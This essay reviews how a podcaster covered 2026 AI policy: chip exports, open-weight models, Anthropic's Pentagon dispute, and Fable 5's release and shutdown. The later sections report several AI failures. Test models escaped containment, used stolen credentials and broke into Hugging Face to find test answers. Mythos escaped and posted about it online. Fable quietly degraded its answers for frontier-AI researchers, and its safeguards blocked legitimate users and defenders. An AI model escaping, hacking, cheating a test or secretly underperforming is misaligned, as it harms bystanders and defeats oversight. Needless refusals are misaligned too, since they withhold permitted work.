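Whittemore thinks the American debate about selling chips to China is out of date. One side wants to keep advanced chips from China to slow its progress in AI, and the other wants to sell it so many Nvidia chips that it stays dependent on American technology. In The AI Daily Brief's *Big Tech Unites for Open Source AI—and Against Anthropic* (2026), he said "that chip has sailed", because China is now building its own chip industry. China relied on American chips for 90% of its needs in 2021 and 60% in 2025, and Morgan Stanley thinks the figure could fall to 25% within five years.

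These numbers count more against trying to keep China dependent than against restricting sales. China's supply chain makes about 28,000 advanced logic chips a month, a fraction of what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces, and the research firm Bernstein expects China to stay behind the United States until at least 2030. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). If he is right, the buyers probably can't easily replace those chips.

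Whittemore's own reaction to the H200 decision also suggests that the restrictions mattered. He wrote in December 2025 that the sales could open up "some serious new possibilities for Chinese AI", which implies that withholding the chips had closed some off. He also made a good counterpoint, that scarcity had forced Chinese developers to be inventive. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models had gone from about 1% of usage to as much as 30% in some weeks. But a cheap model can be widely used without being among the most capable.

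The AI Daily Brief returned to the subject after Huang temporarily left Nvidia in November. The notes to "Washington Is Taking Control of AI" (13 November) describe his departure as a turning point that was empowering China hawks. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him ten days later.

### Open models

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, alarmed officials in Washington, who began to consider a ban. They were particularly angry about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, often to copy its abilities cheaply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that covertly distilled American models on an industrial scale.

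Whittemore blamed bad journalism for much of the panic. Forbes had announced that "the bad guys" now had a model as powerful as Mythos, and he asked listeners to unsubscribe if he ever wrote a headline like that. He said anyone who had used GLM 5.2 could tell that the claim wasn't true. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable on one coding test, but it was far behind Fable overall and well behind Mythos on cybersecurity.

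On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published a letter defending open-weight models. They argued that open models increase competition, let customers control the technology they rely on and give defenders the same tools as attackers. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, which Willison (2026) called the only surprising part of the letter. OpenAI signed late that night after being criticized for not signing, but Anthropic refused to sign.

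Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the support was genuine. Whittemore raised the same doubt by reading out an investor's view that the signatories were losing to OpenAI and Anthropic and wanted to stop them from pulling further ahead. He also quoted people who admired Anthropic for holding out, and took no side in the episode. Companies also have practical reasons to want open models. In "Why Companies Want AI They Can Own", on 5 October, he discussed firms that want AI they can customise and run on their own terms, and whether they could revive American open-weight models.

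Whittemore guessed that Anthropic would not change its mind, and it didn't. He had also said most people assumed the company was lobbying in private for a ban on open models. The next day he reported Amodei's reply that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban". Amodei made three proposals instead:

1. Enforce the export controls on powerful chips more strictly.
2. Crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
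3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Anthropic had previously called for tighter export controls and national security testing, according to the notes to *What the AI Action Plan for the USA Should Be*, an AI Daily Brief episode on what companies wanted from Trump's 2025 plan.

The safety case against releasing the most capable models openly is that nobody can undo the release. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open model, they can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. Amodei most fears that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for military dominance or repression, but he thinks open weights hardly affect that risk. He thinks they do raise the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said in June that Mythos-level hacking ability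 "available for anyone to download" would be a serious concern. Whittemore's point that GLM 5.2 was less capable than Mythos doesn't answer this, because Amodei was talking about what happens when an open model reaches that level.

Whittemore has mostly left the reply to other people. He passed on Deepanshu Sharma's argument, made on X in response to Amodei, that GLM 5.2 had just helped Hugging Face fight off OpenAI's strongest model. He also shared the programmer Harrison Kinsley's view that the real danger was a small group deciding who may have access to intelligence. Whittemore asked his audience to keep that thought in mind. The AI Daily Brief's newsletter made both arguments itself the next day, adding that nobody had explained why those gatekeepers would be "safer, better, or smarter".

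The Hugging Face case shows that open models can help defenders, and that keeping a model closed doesn't keep it under control. But it is only one case, and Amodei claimed that open models might help attackers *more*. Some evidence for that has since appeared. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in attacks from September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. That is reassuring about software, but no defence against a new biological virus can be deployed as quickly as a software update.

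Kinsley's objection is closer to Whittemore's own distrust of power, and it is a fairly strong objection to Amodei's third proposal. Somebody has to decide which models pass a mandatory test, and in August that job seemed to belong to a White House that wouldn't publish its rules. But officials reportedly planned to exempt open-weight models from testing. The Wall Street Journal reported that only American ones would be exempt, while Bloomberg reported that Chinese ones would be too. Either way, some models that can't be recalled after release wouldn't have to be tested before it.

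Whittemore thought the disagreement between the two newspapers might not matter, because Washington has no obvious way to stop a company in China from releasing a model. Amodei had similarly argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not do much to prevent misuse, since the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate businesses. If both are right, American rules can do little about a dangerous Chinese open model once it is out, and preventing its release would take an agreement with Beijing.

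## How does he judge the AI companies and the harm their products do?

Whittemore spends more time on how AI companies use their power and explain themselves than on whether their principles are right. This focus led him to ask good questions about Anthropic in 2026, when it fell out with the Pentagon, then its customers, and then the White House. He was gentler with OpenAI, even after its models broke into another company's systems.

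### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic refused to remove contract limits that barred the US military from using Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had not historically applied to American firms. On 27 February President Trump declared that the US government was finished with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day.

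That night Amodei wrote an angry memo, which soon leaked, and Whittemore devoted much of The AI Daily Brief's *AI Is Officially Political* (2026) to it. Amodei believed OpenAI had accepted a contract without legal restrictions and would rely on its model to refuse forbidden tasks. He called this approach "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", because a model lacks the context that matters, such as whether a human will approve a strike or where the records it is analysing came from.

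Amodei therefore wanted the limits in writing. By his account, the Pentagon accepted everything except a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk, the use that worried Anthropic most. The Pentagon also argued that the law already required a human in the loop for autonomous weapons. Amodei replied that this was only a department policy, which Hegseth could change at any time.

Whittemore relayed all this in detail but did not say whether he agreed. He was more interested in why Amodei had written the memo, in which Amodei also accused Altman of bad faith and said the administration disliked Anthropic for not donating to Trump. Whittemore suggested that the memo might have been strategic, aimed at unhappy OpenAI staff or at customers who disliked the administration. Claude was already second in the App Store and rising. Or it might have been a "crash out", a chief executive venting in private.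 He thought it notable that thezvi, who sympathises with Anthropic, took the second view and considered the remarks about the White House very stupid.

Amodei's motives affect Anthropic's prospects in Washington, but not whether a model can prevent its own misuse. His point about missing context would be just as strong if he had written the memo only to poach engineers. It is harder for him to explain how Anthropic would have enforced a written limit, because an outside supplier can see very little of what happens on classified systems. The contract would have given the company grounds to object to a violation only if it had learned of one.

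Whittemore was much clearer about the government's retaliation. Defence contractors were removing Claude before any formal designation, and one investor said ten of his firm's companies had backed away from using it for defence work. Whittemore called such threats "pernicious" because no business that depends on government contracts will take the chance.

Whittemore left the judgement of OpenAI mostly to others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the company had been trying to calm things down. Altman told his staff that he didn't regret the deal, only the rush to announce it, which had made OpenAI look opportunistic. A few days later Max Schwarzer, who led reinforcement learning at OpenAI, left for Anthropic. Whittemore pointed out that Schwarzer had given a plausible reason for leaving, that he wanted to go back to research after managing people, though almost everyone assumed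 he was protesting.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 45.7% for the company's previous best public model, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Whittemore's newsletter set out three complaints from users about the model in The AI Daily Brief's *Why Fable 5 Is The Most Controversial AI Release Ever* (2026).

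The safeguards against biological and cyber misuse went off constantly. The biomedical researcher Derya Unutmaz said he could not even say hello to the model outside incognito mode. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Businesses were more worried about their data. Anthropic would now hold messages flagged for "potential serious harm" for 30 days, and its employees could read them. This applied even to customers whose agreements said Anthropic would keep nothing. Within about an hour of the launch, The Verge reported that Microsoft had restricted its staff from using Fable.

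The third complaint caused the most anger. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card, the technical report that comes with a model, that Fable would give worse answers to people working on frontier language models, without refusing or telling them that anything had changed. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor pointed out that outside evaluators could no longer trust their measurements. Because the safeguard is hidden, a user who triggers it by mistake doesn't know to complain and just concludes that the model isn't very good.

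The newsletter presented Anthropic's side through research fellow Tom Davidson's reconstruction of the company's reasoning. Davidson starts from the premise that superintelligent AI is the biggest danger. To manage that danger, the leading lab may have to pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which it can do only if it is far ahead. It won't stay far ahead if competitors use its best model for their own AI research, so letting them do that makes a catastrophe more likely. On this view, Anthropic had to hide the limit because competitors would probe a visible one until they found a way around it.

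Davidson rejected the secret degradation anyway, and the newsletter called Anthropic's decision "bad enough on its own" while admitting that the logic behind it was "genuinely uncomfortable". The logic is weaker than it looks, because a large lead lets a lab pause but doesn't oblige it to. Everyone else would have to trust Anthropic to stop at the right moment, and it was asking for that trust while secretly giving some of its customers bad answers. The secrecy was also poorly targeted, because a rival lab has the staff and money to compare Fable's answers with other models' and notice the drop, while a small university group probably doesn't.

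Anthropic backed down in less than 24 hours. It told Wired that it had "made the wrong trade-off" and apologised. From then on, flagged requests would go visibly to an older model, as they already did under the biological and cyber safeguards. If Davidson's reconstruction is right, the company gave up some of the protection it thought it needed, because competitors could now see exactly where the limit was.

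In the newsletter, the lasting issue was how much power the leading lab would have and what it might do with it. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepted that limits on hacking and bioweapons seemed well justified, but objected to limits that stopped developers from building competing technology. The distinction is useful because a lab has an obvious commercial interest in the second kind of limit, so it should have to meet a higher standard of proof for it. Whittemore has kept returning to the question of who decides. The question appears in the notes to "The AI Wealth Problem" (19 October), in The AI Daily Brief's episode list, about Anthropic's plan to devote billions to public benefit.

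The newsletter also judged that the data policy, which Anthropic had not changed, "arguably matters more" than the hidden limits. Anthropic dropped that policy later that year, when it released Fable 5.1. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, attributed the change to Anthropic's need for revenue and strong competition from OpenAI. Large customers can force a change like this by taking their money elsewhere, but outside evaluators spend too little to do that, so they had to rely on public outrage.

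### The government shuts Fable down

In the week of the release, Amodei also published an essay arguing, according to Bloomberg, that the government should be able to block new models. On 12 June the government put export controls on Fable and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered to a few trusted organisations. As a result, the company had to switch both off for everyone.

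The dispute began when Amazon reported that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fable 5 Crisis Continues* (2026) presented both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that Anthropic had marketed Mythos as a cyber weapon and asked for regulation, then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The White House said it had acted as a last resort after hours of asking. Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Amodei spoke to officials three times, asked for more time and information, and would not commit to taking the model down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

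Anthropic had the stronger technical argument. It said that the jailbreak was narrow and that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's research, found that Fable had refused to look for security flaws but would repair them when asked to fix the code. The researchers had not got it to produce working attacks, which the safeguards were meant to prevent. To stop the model from finding bugs while it fixes code, Anthropic would have had to disable much of what programmers pay for.

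The newsletter concluded that "the technical facts almost don't matter". It said that the administration lacked deep technical expertise and that Anthropic believed it could reason the White House into agreement. In its view, Anthropic had to "play ball with the government they have, not the government they'd like". In July, Whittemore similarly complained that the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter were naive about the people in office.

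This is sensible advice for a company whose main product has just gone offline. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent senior security staff to Washington, and that by the end of the month the government had lifted the controls on Mythos and then Fable. But the advice is a poor standard for judging whether a company behaved well. If Anthropic had followed it in February, it would have deleted the phrase about bulk data and signed. Whittemore did not recommend that, and he thought the punishment for refusing was wrong. There must be a point between those two cases at which a company should refuse and accept the consequences, but he hasn't said where.

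He moved on quickly once the model returned. The notes for The AI Daily Brief's *Fable is Back* mention "lingering policy questions" but are mainly about what to try first, such as strategy work and hard technical problems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in a closed environment, with the usual safeguards off. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

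Whittemore first covered the break-in in The AI Daily Brief's *Wait... Just How Good IS GPT-6?* (2026). He treated it as a glimpse of what the next generation of models could do, and followed it with several AI results in mathematics. He said most people presumed that the model was GPT-6. A week later he passed on OpenAI's correction that it was another model, which the company had never meant to release. The incident therefore showed how capable the labs' private models had become, but gave little evidence about GPT-6, the product his audience was waiting for.

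He did not play down the behaviour. He compared it with earlier cases of models leaving their test environments on "a deeply misaligned task", such as the "sandwich incident" that Anthropic reported in April. A researcher eating a sandwich in a park received an email from Mythos saying that it had escaped. Whittemore explained that the researcher was testing whether it could get out, so the escape was part of the exercise. The misaligned part was that Mythos then posted about its success on several obscure websites. The OpenAI case is more troubling, because a test of hacking skill did not call for an attack on a real company.

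Whittemore noted that the models did nothing "particularly malicious" once inside, since they were focused on the test. He read out a similar observation from the lawyer Prinz, that escaped models had not pursued schemes of their own. He also read out a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt thinks that reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, could extend to a takeover if the AI were capable enough.

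These two observations are compatible. A model can do damage without malice if it treats a security barrier as one more step in the task, and Hugging Face had to deal with the same damage either way. Whittemore seemed to recognize this by the end of the episode. He said the entrepreneur Matt Shumer had perfectly described the challenge, which is whether OpenAI can build a model that pursues its goals relentlessly without being reckless about how it reaches them.

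He took a darker view on 29 July, after both companies had published fuller accounts. He said in The AI Daily Brief that most readers would find the situation worse than they had thought. The agent had taken 17,600 actions over two and a half days and used stolen credentials to get into four other services. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said that OpenAI had paused training.

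Whittemore still had little to say about OpenAI's own responsibility. In the first episode he spent more time on the complaint that American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. That is a real problem, and OpenAI responded by giving Hugging Face access to a programme for defenders. But that access doesn't explain why OpenAI's test environment failed to contain its models, or why nobody noticed them leave.

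Other people wanted the focus kept on OpenAI's accountability, including for its lax security and monitoring, as Kahn (2026) described in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. Kahn accepted their point but thought that describing the agents in human terms helped non-experts understand why the attack mattered. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

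Whittemore's milder tone can be defended. Anthropic chose to degrade Fable's answers, whereas OpenAI did not intend the break-in, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent. But Hugging Face was a bystander that had agreed to nothing, and the break-in harmed it more than a day of hidden limits harmed most Fable users. If companies are to be judged by how they use power, running a dangerous experiment with weak containment should count against them too.

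### Which harms he weighs most

Whittemore told listeners in March that he strongly prefers news that is "directly and immediately relevant to you and your lives and your work", and his judgements follow that preference. In the Fable dispute, he ranked a data policy that frightened businesses above a measure meant to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. After the Hugging Face attack, he dwelt on defenders who couldn't get help from the tools they paid for. He gives present harms more weight than long-run risk, and he best describes the harms to people who use AI at work.

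He also considers how AI-generated work affects the people who receive it. In July the publishing platform Substack added a tool that lets readers check whether a post is AI-written, but it did not ban such posts. Whittemore liked this as a "middle space" between dismissing AI-assisted writing and ignoring its worst effects, and thought society would need more experiments like it. The notes to his 2 November episode on "slop", or careless AI-made work, describe how it saves the sender the effort of thinking and leaves that effort to the recipient.

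Whittemore prefers to focus on present harms rather than extinction, which has the practical advantage that people can check whether a remedy works. A company can count how often its safeguards block a legitimate researcher, and a customer can read the new terms on data. But the Hugging Face attack belongs to both debates. It took up days of a company's work in July, and it was also a small, survivable example of the loss of control that Greenblatt worries about. When the Texas congressman Greg Casar responded by demanding mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, Whittemore regretted Casar's anti-AI positioning but observed that his proposals were fairly close to what OpenAI would be asking Congress to pass.
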